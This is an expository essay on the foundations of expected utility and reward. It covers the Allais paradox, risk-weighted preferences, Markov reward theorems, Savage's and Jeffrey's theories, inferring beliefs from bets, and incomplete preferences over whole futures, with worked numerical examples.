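If someone tosses a fair coin forever, every particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of zero. Multiplying each future's utility by its probability and adding up the results would then give zero whatever the utilities were. We have to assign probabilities to sets of futures instead, but we can't do this for every set. Given the usual axioms of mathematics, some sets of sequences are so irregular that no probability for them fits the symmetry of a fair coin.

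The standard solution first assigns probabilities to sets of futures that start in the same way, such as 1/8 to the futures that begin with three heads. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a classical theorem to extend these probabilities to the much larger family of sets built from them. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the irregular sets by defining a lottery over endless futures as a sequence of ordinary lotteries over longer and longer beginnings. Assuming two axioms, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) derives a person's preferences between lotteries over endless futures from their preferences between finite stretches.

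The probabilities of the continuations sometimes add up to less than the probability of the beginning. Suppose a forecasting program gives a probability of 0.5 to futures that begin with a year in the library, 0.3 to those that continue with a second year there, and 0.1 to those that continue elsewhere. This leaves 0.1 unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter discuss interpreting it as the probability that the future stops after the first year, as if the person had died. The utility function must then assign a number to that one-year future. But the program may have failed to predict what comes next, and Wyeth and Hutter think it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

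Even after any problems with the probabilities are resolved, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in this form cover only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes raise further problems if there is no limit to how good a future can be.

### The Allais choices

People break the independence axiom more often than any other. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In a version with round numbers, a person chooses first between gambles A and B, and then between C and D, with each gamble decided by drawing one of a hundred tickets.

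| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain. They also choose D, because a 10 percent chance of five million looks better than an 11 percent chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring A to B means that

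0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing),

and preferring D to C means exactly the reverse. The table shows why. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he was at first drawn to the popular choices. He then laid them out by ticket and changed his mind.

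Others have defended the popular choices without giving up independence. They argue that someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and may never forgive themselves. With D, the same ticket also leaves the person with nothing, but they have only lost a gamble they were unlikely to win. This difference matters to the person, so the two futures should count as different outcomes.

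Suppose that an ordinary "nothing" is worth 0, one million is worth 1 and five million is worth 1.2. Then D is worth 0.12 and C is worth 0.11, so the person chooses D. If "nothing, with regret" is worth x, then B is worth 0.89 + 0.12 + 0.01x, or 1.01 + 0.01x. A is worth 1, so the person chooses A over B if x is below −1. Regret would then have to lower the value of getting nothing by more than a million dollars would raise it. If five million were worth only 1.11, a much milder regret would be enough, with any x below −0.1.

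This reply is almost unavoidable for a definition based on complete futures, because regret is part of how a life goes. The reply also makes independence harder to test, since an observer can explain away an apparent violation by adding a feeling to the description of one of the outcomes. Broome tried to limit such moves with his rule on when outcomes count as different.

The theorem also becomes harder to apply. It requires the person to rank every mixture of futures, and some mixtures make no sense once the futures include the person's choices. One possible future is "a million dollars after choosing the sure thing". A gamble can't have that future as a prize, because anyone who wins it by gambling has not chosen the sure thing. The person can still imagine the comparison, as Maurice could imagine his impossible choice, but the utility function now depends on how the person ranks gambles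 that could never be offered.

### Caring about the spread

Regret doesn't explain every case. Someone may prefer A to B and D to C simply because A has no bad outcome, even if they will never learn which gamble they took or which ticket they drew. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this can be rational. On her view, people decide how much each outcome matters to them, and they may also decide how much weight to give a gamble's worse outcomes compared with its better ones. A person draws only one ticket, so a high average does little for them if they draw the bad one.

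Buchak's formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement and the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks small chances of improvement proportionally more than large ones.

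Suppose a person uses this cautious function and values winning nothing at 0, one million at 1 and five million at 2. A is worth 1. B offers a 99 percent chance of at least one million and a 10 percent chance of five million, which adds another 1, so B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The person therefore makes the popular choices, A over B and D over C, even though regret isn't counted as part of any outcome.

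Critics often object that preferences like these lead people to abandon their own plans. Suppose someone checks the ticket and announces only whether it is between 12 and 100. If it is, the person receives a million. If it is not, the person can take a certain million or a 10 in 11 chance of five million. Before the announcement, planning to take the certain million amounts to choosing A and planning to gamble amounts to choosing B, so this cautious person plans to take the million. But if they then face the choice, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the certain million is still worth 1, so they gamble. Chew and Epstein's proof ruled out such reversals by assumption.

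Defenders of such preferences can answer that the person foresees the reversal and can either stick to the plan or remove the later choice in advance. Sticking to the plan means acting against the preference the person has by then, and removing the choice may cost money. People still disagree about whether this makes the preferences irrational or merely inconvenient.

If Buchak is right, a person can have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries over futures that no expected utility function reproduces. Russell's definition would still work, since it requires only a ranking, but anyone using it would have to learn the person's attitude to risk as well as their utilities. Accepting this seems better than treating the spread of a lottery like regret and including it in the description of each future. "Five million" would then be a different outcome in every lottery that offered it, so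 no outcome could appear in two lotteries and the independence axiom would no longer constrain the ranking.

### From one number to a sum of rewards

The utility function described so far assigns a single number to an entire future. In reinforcement learning, a system instead receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to maximize the total. The AI researcher Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing such a total, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

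Any utility function over finite histories can be put in this form trivially, by making the reward for each step the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. Suppose the daughter who promised to burn her father's diaries has a utility of 2 after making the promise, 10 if she then burns them unread and −5 if she reads them. Burning them earns 8 and reading them earns −7, so the rewards add up to the right total. But if she had made no promise, reading the diaries might have earned a positive reward. The reward for an act depends on everything that came before it, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

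A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which step t happens first and then lottery A follows. The axiom requires that each step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the person is indifferent between

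1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B

and

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

For example, suppose γ(t) = 1, where t is a dull year of waiting, and let A be a wonderful career and B a poor one. The first option is an even chance of A after the wait or B immediately. The second is an even chance of B after the wait or A immediately. Both give the same chance of each career and the same chance of a year's wait. They differ only in which career the wait delays. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between them, however much better A is than B.

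If the wait is worth −1, A is worth 10 and B is worth 2, both options are worth 5.5. An impatient person with γ(t) = 0.5 would value them at 3 and 5, because delaying the better career loses more value. For this person, the axiom requires indifference when the chance of the future that includes the wait is two-thirds rather than one-half, which makes both options worth 10/3.

From the five axioms Bowling and colleagues derive the Markov reward theorem, which they have also written out for the computer proof checker Lean. The proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, call the utility of step t alone r(t), and let B in the axiom be the empty history. The indifference then becomes an equation between expected utilities, and multiplying out gives

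u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every finite history h. Applying this again and again turns the utility of a history into a sum of rewards, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. The converse holds too, so preferences that break any of the five axioms have no such representation. The person's preferences fix the discounts, and they fix the rewards except for the choice of unit.

The fifth axiom is a much less plausible requirement on people than the other four. It implies that adding the same step to the start of two futures never reverses a person's preference between them. The daughter's promise does reverse her preference, because it turns reading the diaries from something she would enjoy into something she would regret.

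### What rewards cannot express

A smaller example shows how rewards fail. A woman has a drink in the morning and another in the afternoon, and she wants one tea and one coffee, in either order. Let c be the reward for tea in the afternoon and d the reward for coffee in the afternoon. If she had tea in the morning, she should have coffee next, so d must be greater than c. If she had coffee in the morning, c must be greater than d. No values of c and d satisfy both conditions, and discounting the afternoon doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards equally. This is a version of a 2021 result by Abel and colleagues, restated by Abel and Ho, that some ways of dividing policies, or rules of behaviour, into acceptable and unacceptable ones can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

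Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, checking for every pair whether one can express all the policy rankings that the other can. They assumed a constant discount below 1, which means that a tiny change in behaviour can change the total discounted reward only by a tiny amount. Markov rewards therefore cannot express an objective whose value jumps when behaviour changes slightly. Suppose a recovering alcoholic cares only about never drinking again, in a future without end. He certainly succeeds if his daily chance of relapse is zero, but with any constant positive chance, whether one in a billion or one in ten, he will eventually relapse with probability 1. A discounted sum that gave all the positive chances the same value would have to give zero chance that value too, so it cannot express his preference.

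His preferences still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A utility function on whole futures can represent them by assigning 1 to futures in which he never drinks and 0 to the rest, but that utility can't be divided into daily rewards.

Other objectives cannot be expressed even by utility functions on whole futures. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting something to happen with at least a certain probability and not caring about any probability beyond that. A mother who wants at least a 50 percent chance that her son will come home is indifferent between a 50 percent chance and certainty. Mixing each of these equally with a lottery in which he never comes home reduces the chances to 25 and 50 percent. She strongly prefers the second, which violates independence. Subramani and colleagues also show that some lexicographic rankings of policies cannot be represented by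 any function that gives each policy a single number, for much the same reason as the ranking of the man with the forest.

When only finitely many futures are possible, by the theorem, any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that no utility function can represent violates independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone would gain much from a more expressive language. The example of the mother suggests that most people might not. If she really would not care whether her son's chances were 50 or 100 percent, expected utility misrepresents her, but most parents who name a threshold would be glad to exceed it.

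### Adding memory

The woman's problem with tea and coffee disappears if the description of each afternoon includes what she drank that morning. Each of the four combinations of morning and afternoon drink can then have its own reward. Much of the recent work on rewards is about which information from the past to include in such descriptions.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) have a system keep a running total of its past rewards. This helps with goals such as finishing as close as possible to a target. If the system has already gained the point it needs by chance, it should avoid the next one. Otherwise it should try to get it, so it needs to know its score. They trained a single system to play the video game Pong and could then tell it which final score to aim for. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025)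 replaces the discounted sum with other ways of combining rewards over time, and takes no position on whether the reward hypothesis is true.

Haskell asks how little memory a given set of preferences requires. He starts from the full history and merges two pasts if they have led to the same physical situation, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. For problems with a fixed number of periods, he proves that this gives the smallest memory that still lets someone evaluate the future one step at a time. The woman would need to remember only her morning drink, and the daughter only whether she made a promise.

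## Where the probabilities come from

We could calculate that the library was worth 55 and the mine 52 only because the example supplied the probabilities. Nobody can look up the chance that a job in a library will lead to a brilliant life. The probabilities in a lottery over complete futures have to be somebody's beliefs, most obviously those of the person doing the ranking. One could ask the person for them, but *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains that economists usually infer beliefs from preferences, partly to make sure that they have found the beliefs on which the person would act.

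In 1926, Frank Ramsey worked out how to infer a person's probabilities from their preferences. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) describes his method. Ramsey first put the person's outcomes on a numerical scale, using a proposition that the person thinks is as likely to be true as false and doesn't otherwise care about. Suppose the person is then indifferent between an outcome worth 8 for certain and a gamble that yields an outcome worth 10 if it rains and one worth 2 if it doesn't. Their degree of belief in rain must be (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75 percent.

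### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Ramsey's work had little influence at first. Most economists adopted Savage's theory, from *The Foundations of Statistics*. In this theory, a state describes everything outside the person's control that affects how things turn out. A consequence is something that matters to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) gives the example of someone who can walk or take the bus to an appointment.

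| Act | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | very late (−2) | early (1) |
| Walk | a little late (−1) | a little late (−1) |

If heavy traffic has probability h, the bus is worth −2h + (1 − h) = 1 − 3h. Walking is worth −1, so the bus is better if h is below two-thirds. An observer who knew these utilities and saw the person walk could conclude that the person thought the chance of heavy traffic was at least two-thirds.

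Savage derived both the utilities and the probabilities from preferences. To find out whether a woman thinks rain is more likely than a train strike, we can ask whether she would rather win a prize if it rains or the same prize if there is a strike. To get a number, we can compare rain with coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and if she doesn't care which sequence she bets on, she must think them equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is almost exactly 30 percent.

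This works only if her preferences are orderly, as Savage's postulates require. Her preferences must form a ranking. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, that shared consequence must not affect her choice between them. The popular Allais choices violate this requirement. Her order of preference between two consequences must be the same in every state she thinks possible, and the size of the prize must not affect which event she prefers to bet on. She must prefer at least one consequence to another. The world must also be divisible into events so small that changing an act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. A final postulate covers acts with infinitely many consequences.

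Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these postulates behaves as if they had a single probability function P over states and a utility function u over consequences, with limits on how good or bad a consequence can be. With finitely many consequences, they prefer act f to act g exactly when

Σ P(f yields x) u(x) > Σ P(g yields x) u(x),

where each sum runs over the consequences x. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as it was for von Neumann and Morgenstern. But they had to be told the probabilities, and Savage derived them.

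### Consequences that cannot move between states

To compare two consequences, Savage compared two constant acts, each of which has the same consequence in every state. His proof therefore needs a constant act for every consequence. Gaifman and Liu illustrate how strange this is with a traveller who could reach a nearby city by plane or by train. She chooses the plane, then learns at the airport that the flight is cancelled. "Arrived by plane at six" is a possible consequence of her choice if the flight runs. The constant act for this consequence would have her arrive by plane at six even in the state where the flight is cancelled.

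Savage's omelet example has the same difficulty, because one of its constant acts makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook could imagine such an act, but they object that he would also have to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary options.

If the consequences are complete futures, constant acts, which lead to the same consequence in every state, are impossible. A complete future specifies whether the flight ran, so it can only follow from a state that agrees with it. Suppose there are two states, flight and no flight, and two futures compatible with each. There are 4² = 16 ways to assign one of the four futures to each state, but only 2 × 2 = 4 of them are possible. With ten states and five futures compatible with each, there are 50¹⁰ assignments, of which 5¹⁰ are possible, or one in ten billion. Savage's theorem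 requires the person to rank all the assignments, including the impossible ones. He had in mind simplified problems, which he called small worlds, where a consequence could be as brief as "a five-egg omelet".

Gaifman and Liu proved that most of the constant acts are unnecessary. Two are enough, provided that the person prefers one to the other. Suppose the traveller would be glad to receive $100 whatever happened to her flight, and give this a utility of 1 and receiving nothing a utility of 0. Bets with these two prizes reveal her probabilities. Say that she thinks the flight has an 80 percent chance of running. To find the utility of arriving by plane, we offer her two acts:

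- she arrives by plane if the flight runs, and gets nothing otherwise;
- she gets $100 if the flight runs and some further event happens, and nothing otherwise.

We then vary the further event until she is indifferent between the two acts. If this happens when the second act has a 60 percent chance of paying, arriving by plane has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The comparison does not require her to imagine landing in a plane that did not take off.

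However, the result covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Savage had considered this restriction, noting that one could round the length of a life to the nearest microsecond and assume that nobody lives for more than a thousand years, which leaves a finite number of lifespans. He rejected the idea because similar reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that a theory of personal belief only has to handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. They also dropped Savage's assumption that every infinite combination of events is itself an event, so the theory needs only as many events as there are whole numbers, rather than as many as there are points on a line.

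When outcomes are complete futures, however, no act is constant, so even a requirement of two constant acts cannot be met. Nor can we substitute two acts of constant value, each leading to different but equally good futures in different states. To identify such an act, we would already have to know how the person compares futures across states, and bets do not reveal this.

### The husband's bet

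The economist Robert Aumann described a case of this kind in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in a book in 1987. A man loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation to survive. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He may think her chances are even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because money would be nearly worthless to him without her. Aumann concluded that nothing in this situation is a consequence in Savage's sense, meaning something that has the same value in every state.

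In a reply that Karni quotes, Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious but thought that some departure from common sense was acceptable to fit a problem into the theory. He wrote that he "should not mind being hung" if it did no damage to his health or reputation. He could likewise contemplate the wife dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health.

Baccelli considers several ways the husband, Mr. Smith, might react to his wife's death. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, and any sum of money would be worth half as much to him as a widower. A $100 bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and Savage's method assigns him a probability of two-thirds that she will live. If money would mean nothing to him as a widower, the method assigns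 him a probability of 1 that she will live.

In another version, grief makes Mr. Smith cautious, so that $x is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. Suppose he can bet either that she dies, which has a 50 percent chance, or that she survives and a certain ball is drawn from an urn, which has a 10 percent chance. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 5 and the bet on the urn is worth 10. With a prize of $9, the bet on her death is worth 1.5 and the bet on the urn is worth 0.9. The event he seems to consider more likely therefore depends on the prize. This violates one of Savage's postulates, so the problem can be detected from his choices. In the version where her death halves the value of money to him, the mistake can't be detected from his bets.

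A bet reveals only the product of a state's probability and the value of the prize in that state, so doubling the probability and halving the value would fit the same bet. *State-Dependent Utilities* illustrates this with two currencies. Suppose that a pound will be worth either $1 or $2 tomorrow, and that a trader's bets imply she thinks the two rates are equally likely if we assume a dollar has the same value to her at either rate. If we assume instead that a pound has the same value to her at either rate, the same bets imply a probability of one-third for the $1 rate and two-thirds for the $2 rate. Both descriptions satisfy Savage's theory. They differ only in which acts they treat as constant, and her choices don't determine which acts those are.

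Savage's other answer to cases where a consequence's value may change with the state was to describe the consequence more fully. "$100 and she has died" is then a different consequence from "$100 and she is alive", and can be worth less. A ranking of complete futures makes this distinction automatically. But as Baccelli points out, the fuller description brings back impossible acts in Savage's theory, because a constant act would have to yield "$50 and the operation succeeded" even when the operation fails.

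All the ways around this problem use choices that nobody could face. Karni suggests that the husband imagine a new treatment that is sure to save his wife, together with a bet on whether the old operation would have worked. Since she lives either way, the $100 is worth the same to him whether he wins it on the operation or on the coin, so he should be indifferent between the two bets if he thinks the operation had an even chance of working. But if the new treatment replaces the operation, nobody can find out whether the operation would have worked, so the bet can't be settled.

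Karni and the economist David Schmeidler devised a more general method, which Baccelli favours. They add a second set of preferences, over lotteries with stated probabilities and prizes such as "$100 and she is alive". The husband's own beliefs don't affect these comparisons, which show that money would be worth half as much to him if she died. His ordinary bets had suggested odds of two to one on her survival. Correcting for the difference in value gives his actual belief of even odds. The method can't recover the exact beliefs of a man to whom money would mean nothing if she died, but it can establish that he ignores bets on her death because he wouldn't care about the prize, not because he thinks her death impossible.

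Some of these comparisons are odd. The husband may have to choose between a lottery that gives his wife a 90 percent chance of living and one that gives her a 20 percent chance, although he has only one set of beliefs about her operation. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond real choices in a similar way. An economist who wants to study only behaviour will find this hard to accept. It is less of a problem for Russell's definition, because the definition already relies on hypothetical choices and a ranking of lotteries over complete futures includes the comparisons that Karni and Schmeidler need.

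### Ranking propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), does not use constant acts. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its main theorem. In this theory, people rank propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the plane", and they prefer one proposition to another if, roughly, they would find it better news. States, acts and consequences are all propositions, so people can also have beliefs about what they themselves will do, which Savage's theory does not allow.

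Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability V(X). If X can be true in n ways, X₁ to Xₙ, which exclude one another and cover every possibility, then

V(X) = [P(X₁)V(X₁) + P(X₂)V(X₂) + … + P(Xₙ)V(Xₙ)] / P(X).

Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will choose the plane. This divides into a 30 percent chance that she chooses it and arrives on time (desirability 10), a 15 percent chance that she chooses it and arrives late (4), and a 5 percent chance that she chooses it and the airline cancels the flight (−8). The desirability of "I choose the plane" is

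(0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × (−8)) / 0.50 = 3.2/0.50 = 6.4.

If "I choose the train" has a desirability of 5, the plane, at 6.4, is better news. The plane's desirability doesn't depend on how she divides up the cases. If she combines "on time" and "late" into one case, that case has a desirability of 3.6/0.45 = 8, and averaging it with cancellation gives 6.4 again.

Here too, the probabilities come from preferences, but without bets. The main axiom, averaging, requires that "X or Y" be no better news than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers one Los Angeles museum to another, and who should rank "I visit one or the other" between the two visits. Where it falls between them depends on how probable each visit is. Suppose X and Y are equally good news, Z is worse, and no two of them can be true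 together. If the person would rather hear "Y or Z" than "X or Z", they must think Y more probable than X, because the more probable Y is, the less likely it is that "Y or Z" means Z. A second axiom, impartiality, ensures that the results of such comparisons are consistent.

Jeffrey thought the theory's main virtue was that it "makes no use of the notion of a gamble". Bolker objected to asking a person about "events or lotteries he feels cannot occur", and this theory doesn't require that. The traveller can compare "I arrive by plane" with "the airline cancels my flight and I go home", because each is possible, and she never has to consider arriving by a cancelled plane. The theory also lets people rank news such as "I have a million dollars after choosing the sure thing", which no gamble could offer as a prize.

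The theory also does not require complete futures. In Bolker's version, every possible proposition can be made more specific, so no description of the future is complete. This suits people who may discover that their list of questions about the future was incomplete. It also suits brief labels such as Russell's "librarian", because the person ranks the proposition "I become a librarian" itself.

How good an act is as news can differ from how much good it would do. A man who believes that sick people see doctors more often may find "I see a doctor tomorrow" bad news, even if the visit could only help him. Evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theorists recommend the act with the best effects, which they calculate using different probabilities. Joyce (1999) says in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* that Bolker's theorem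 can support evidential decision theory, and that causal decision theory's main weakness had always been the lack of an adequate theorem of its own.

### The missing uniqueness

In Jeffrey's theory, unlike in Savage's, a person's preferences don't determine unique probabilities. For example, there could be two accounts of what a woman believes and wants while she waits for one of three results.

| Result | Probability, first account | Desirability, first account | Probability, second account | Desirability, second account |
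|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 6 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.4 | −6 | 0.2 | −12 |

In the first account, she thinks the good and bad results are equally likely. In the second, she thinks the good result is more likely than the bad one, but the bad result is worse for her than in the first account. Yet every proposition about the results has the same place in the ranking in both accounts. "Good or neutral" has a desirability of 4 in the first and 3 in the second, which puts it between "good" and "neutral" both times. "Good or bad" has a desirability of 0 in both. We therefore can't determine which account is right from her preferences among these propositions.

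If a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0, the general rule for producing such alternatives is

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X)/(1 + cV(X)),

where c is a fixed number, 1/12 in the example. The rule works only if 1 + cV(X) is positive for every X, since the new probabilities must be positive. If some propositions are bad without limit, no positive c meets this condition, and if some are good without limit, no negative c does. The probabilities are therefore unique if desirability has no limit in either direction. Otherwise they are not, although the range of alternatives may be narrow. Unlimited desirability causes trouble of its own for expected utility. A simpler remedy is to ask the person directly which of two propositions they think more probable, as *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions in the discussion below it.

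The loss is smaller than it looks, because Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that the same prize is worth the same in every state. The case of Mr. Smith shows that choices can't confirm this assumption. In both theories, we need evidence beyond a person's choices to separate their beliefs from their desires.

### Demski's case against utility over worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski used Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view that he thought many people working on AI took for granted. In this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent has a utility function that gives every world a number, which a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. Someone who cares about beauty would then need a utility function that could detect beauty in a list of particle positions. Demski prefers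 to start from what the agent can think about, which makes tables and chairs as basic as quarks. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

His main example is a button that an agent can press on any day. The outcome is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates the utility would have to search for the 1. If the agent never presses the button, the search never ends, because a 1 could still follow any finite number of zeros. So no program can calculate this utility function.

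But an agent can use expected values, which can be easy to calculate even when the utility of a whole world is not. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent probability of never pressing the button, a 45 percent probability of pressing it on the first day, 22.5 percent on the second, and so on, halving each time. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the probability of ever pressing has fallen to about 53 percent and the expected value to about 0.6. After ten days, the expected value is about −9.8. Demski does not claim that using expected values prevents procrastination. In more complicated cases, an agent could coherently expect to press the button soon and still put it off forever.

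In the comments on Demski's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that agents should not need a complete theory of physics before they can have preferences, but she thinks this is compatible with a utility function. The function could apply to a world described in terms of everyday things, such as people, with physics serving only as a more detailed account of how those things behave. She also considers Jeffrey's theory an incomplete solution because it doesn't specify the language in which agents form propositions or how they should revise desirabilities as they learn.

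Kosoy also has a counterexample to the argument from the button. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Running the program for n steps shows whether the button is pressed on day n. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no computer can calculate exactly. The expectation is therefore uncomputable, as the utility function was. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs preferences like these, which may leave an agent with no best course of action. Demski replies that he doesn't want to rule out any coherent preference that people might turn out to have.

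Another commenter, zulupineapple, argues that worlds are meant to be models in the agent's head rather than lists of quarks, and that two worlds are enough if all that matters is whether someone presses the button. Demski accepts that worlds are closer to what an agent imagines, but replies that nobody finishes imagining one, because there is always another fact to add. Both points seem right. Two worlds are enough for someone who is sure that nothing else matters, but ranking complete futures was meant to avoid having to be sure of that. Demski later conceded that he had argued against a more extreme view than necessary, and that one can reject worlds as the basis of utility without taking a view on what computers can calculate.

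Detailed futures are still useful because people's beliefs may be wrong. Suppose a man gives "I become a librarian" a desirability of 50, a healthy life as a miner 60 and a miner's life with lung disease −40. He thinks that 1 percent of miners get the disease, so he gives "I become a miner" a desirability of 59. If the true figure is 20 percent, mining has a desirability of only 40 by his own values. An adviser who simply followed his ranking of the two jobs would recommend mining. To do better, the adviser has to split "I become a miner" into cases and average their desirabilities using the right probabilities. The cases have to be detailed enough that the man's mistakes no longer affect how he values each one, though they don't have to be complete futures. A complete future is always detailed enough because it leaves him no facts to be wrong about.

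## Futures a person cannot compare

The completeness axiom rules out the answer "I can't compare them". This is a much stronger assumption for whole futures than for pizzas.

Suppose a woman watches films of two civilisations, each lasting ten thousand years. In the first, a few million people live among old forests, make music and rarely quarrel. In the second, people settle a hundred planets and learn far more about the universe, but many of their colonies fail. She has no questions left about what happens in either film, but she still can't say which future she prefers.

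A person who prefers neither of two futures may be indifferent between them, or she may have what philosophers call a preferential gap, finding neither at least as good as the other. Completeness allows indifference but not gaps. She would pick one of the futures in either case if she had to, so a single choice would not reveal whether she was indifferent or had a gap.

### The small-improvement test

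If everyone in the quiet future had one more healthy week of life, the woman would prefer that version to the original. If she had been indifferent between the original and the restless future, the extra week would make her choose the improved version over the restless one, just as an extra dollar decides a choice between two envelopes with ten dollars in each. But she still cannot choose, so she was not indifferent.

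*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes the same pattern in a choice of career. Patricia compares an artist's life with a banker's, and adding $1,000 to the salary in one life does not make it better than the other. Both lives are specified in full, so her hesitation does not come from uncertainty about how they would turn out.

A gap is also different from not having thought about the question. A ranking of futures is only a disposition to answer if asked, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) treats all preferences this way. On this view, people don't violate completeness just because they have never considered some futures. They violate it only if, after comparing two futures, they would still rank neither at least as high as the other.

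The test relies on transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between the restless future and each version of the quiet one, because a week seems too little to matter, and still prefer the quiet future with longer lives when comparing the two quiet ones directly. That ranking would be complete but not transitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out which conditions of rationality the test needs to reveal incompleteness. They suggest that the woman's answers may be a problem for rational choice only if her preferences are complete.

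The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such options are comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument, applied to the two civilisations, starts with a dreary version of the quiet future that is clearly worse than the restless one. We then improve it in tiny steps until it becomes the quiet future in the film. Chang thinks no tiny step could turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so the quiet and restless futures must be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they are on a par. One can reply that "comparable" may be vague, as "heap" is. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

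Parity and incomparability both violate the axiom, because in each case neither future is at least as good as the other in her ranking.

### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. They wrote in 1944 that a theory without it was possible and would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop such a theory.

Aumann dropped the completeness axiom in a 1962 paper. Gustafsson retells his example of a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. Between these cases there may be a range of probabilities, say from 40 to 60 percent, in which the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent, rather than an exact probability at which they are indifferent. The method of measuring utility by repeated halving would then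 stop working when a question fell inside that range.

Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives the higher average to whichever lottery the person prefers, and equal averages when the person is indifferent. The trouble is that such a function also puts lotteries in order when the person has no preference, so nobody can recover the gaps from it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solve this by using a set of utility functions, U. For any lotteries p and q,

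p ≽ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

Suppose the woman's preferences correspond to two functions, one that emphasises contentment and one that emphasises discovery.

| Future | Contentment function | Discovery function |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10 | 4 |
| Quiet, with the extra week | 11 | 5 |
| Restless | 3 | 9 |

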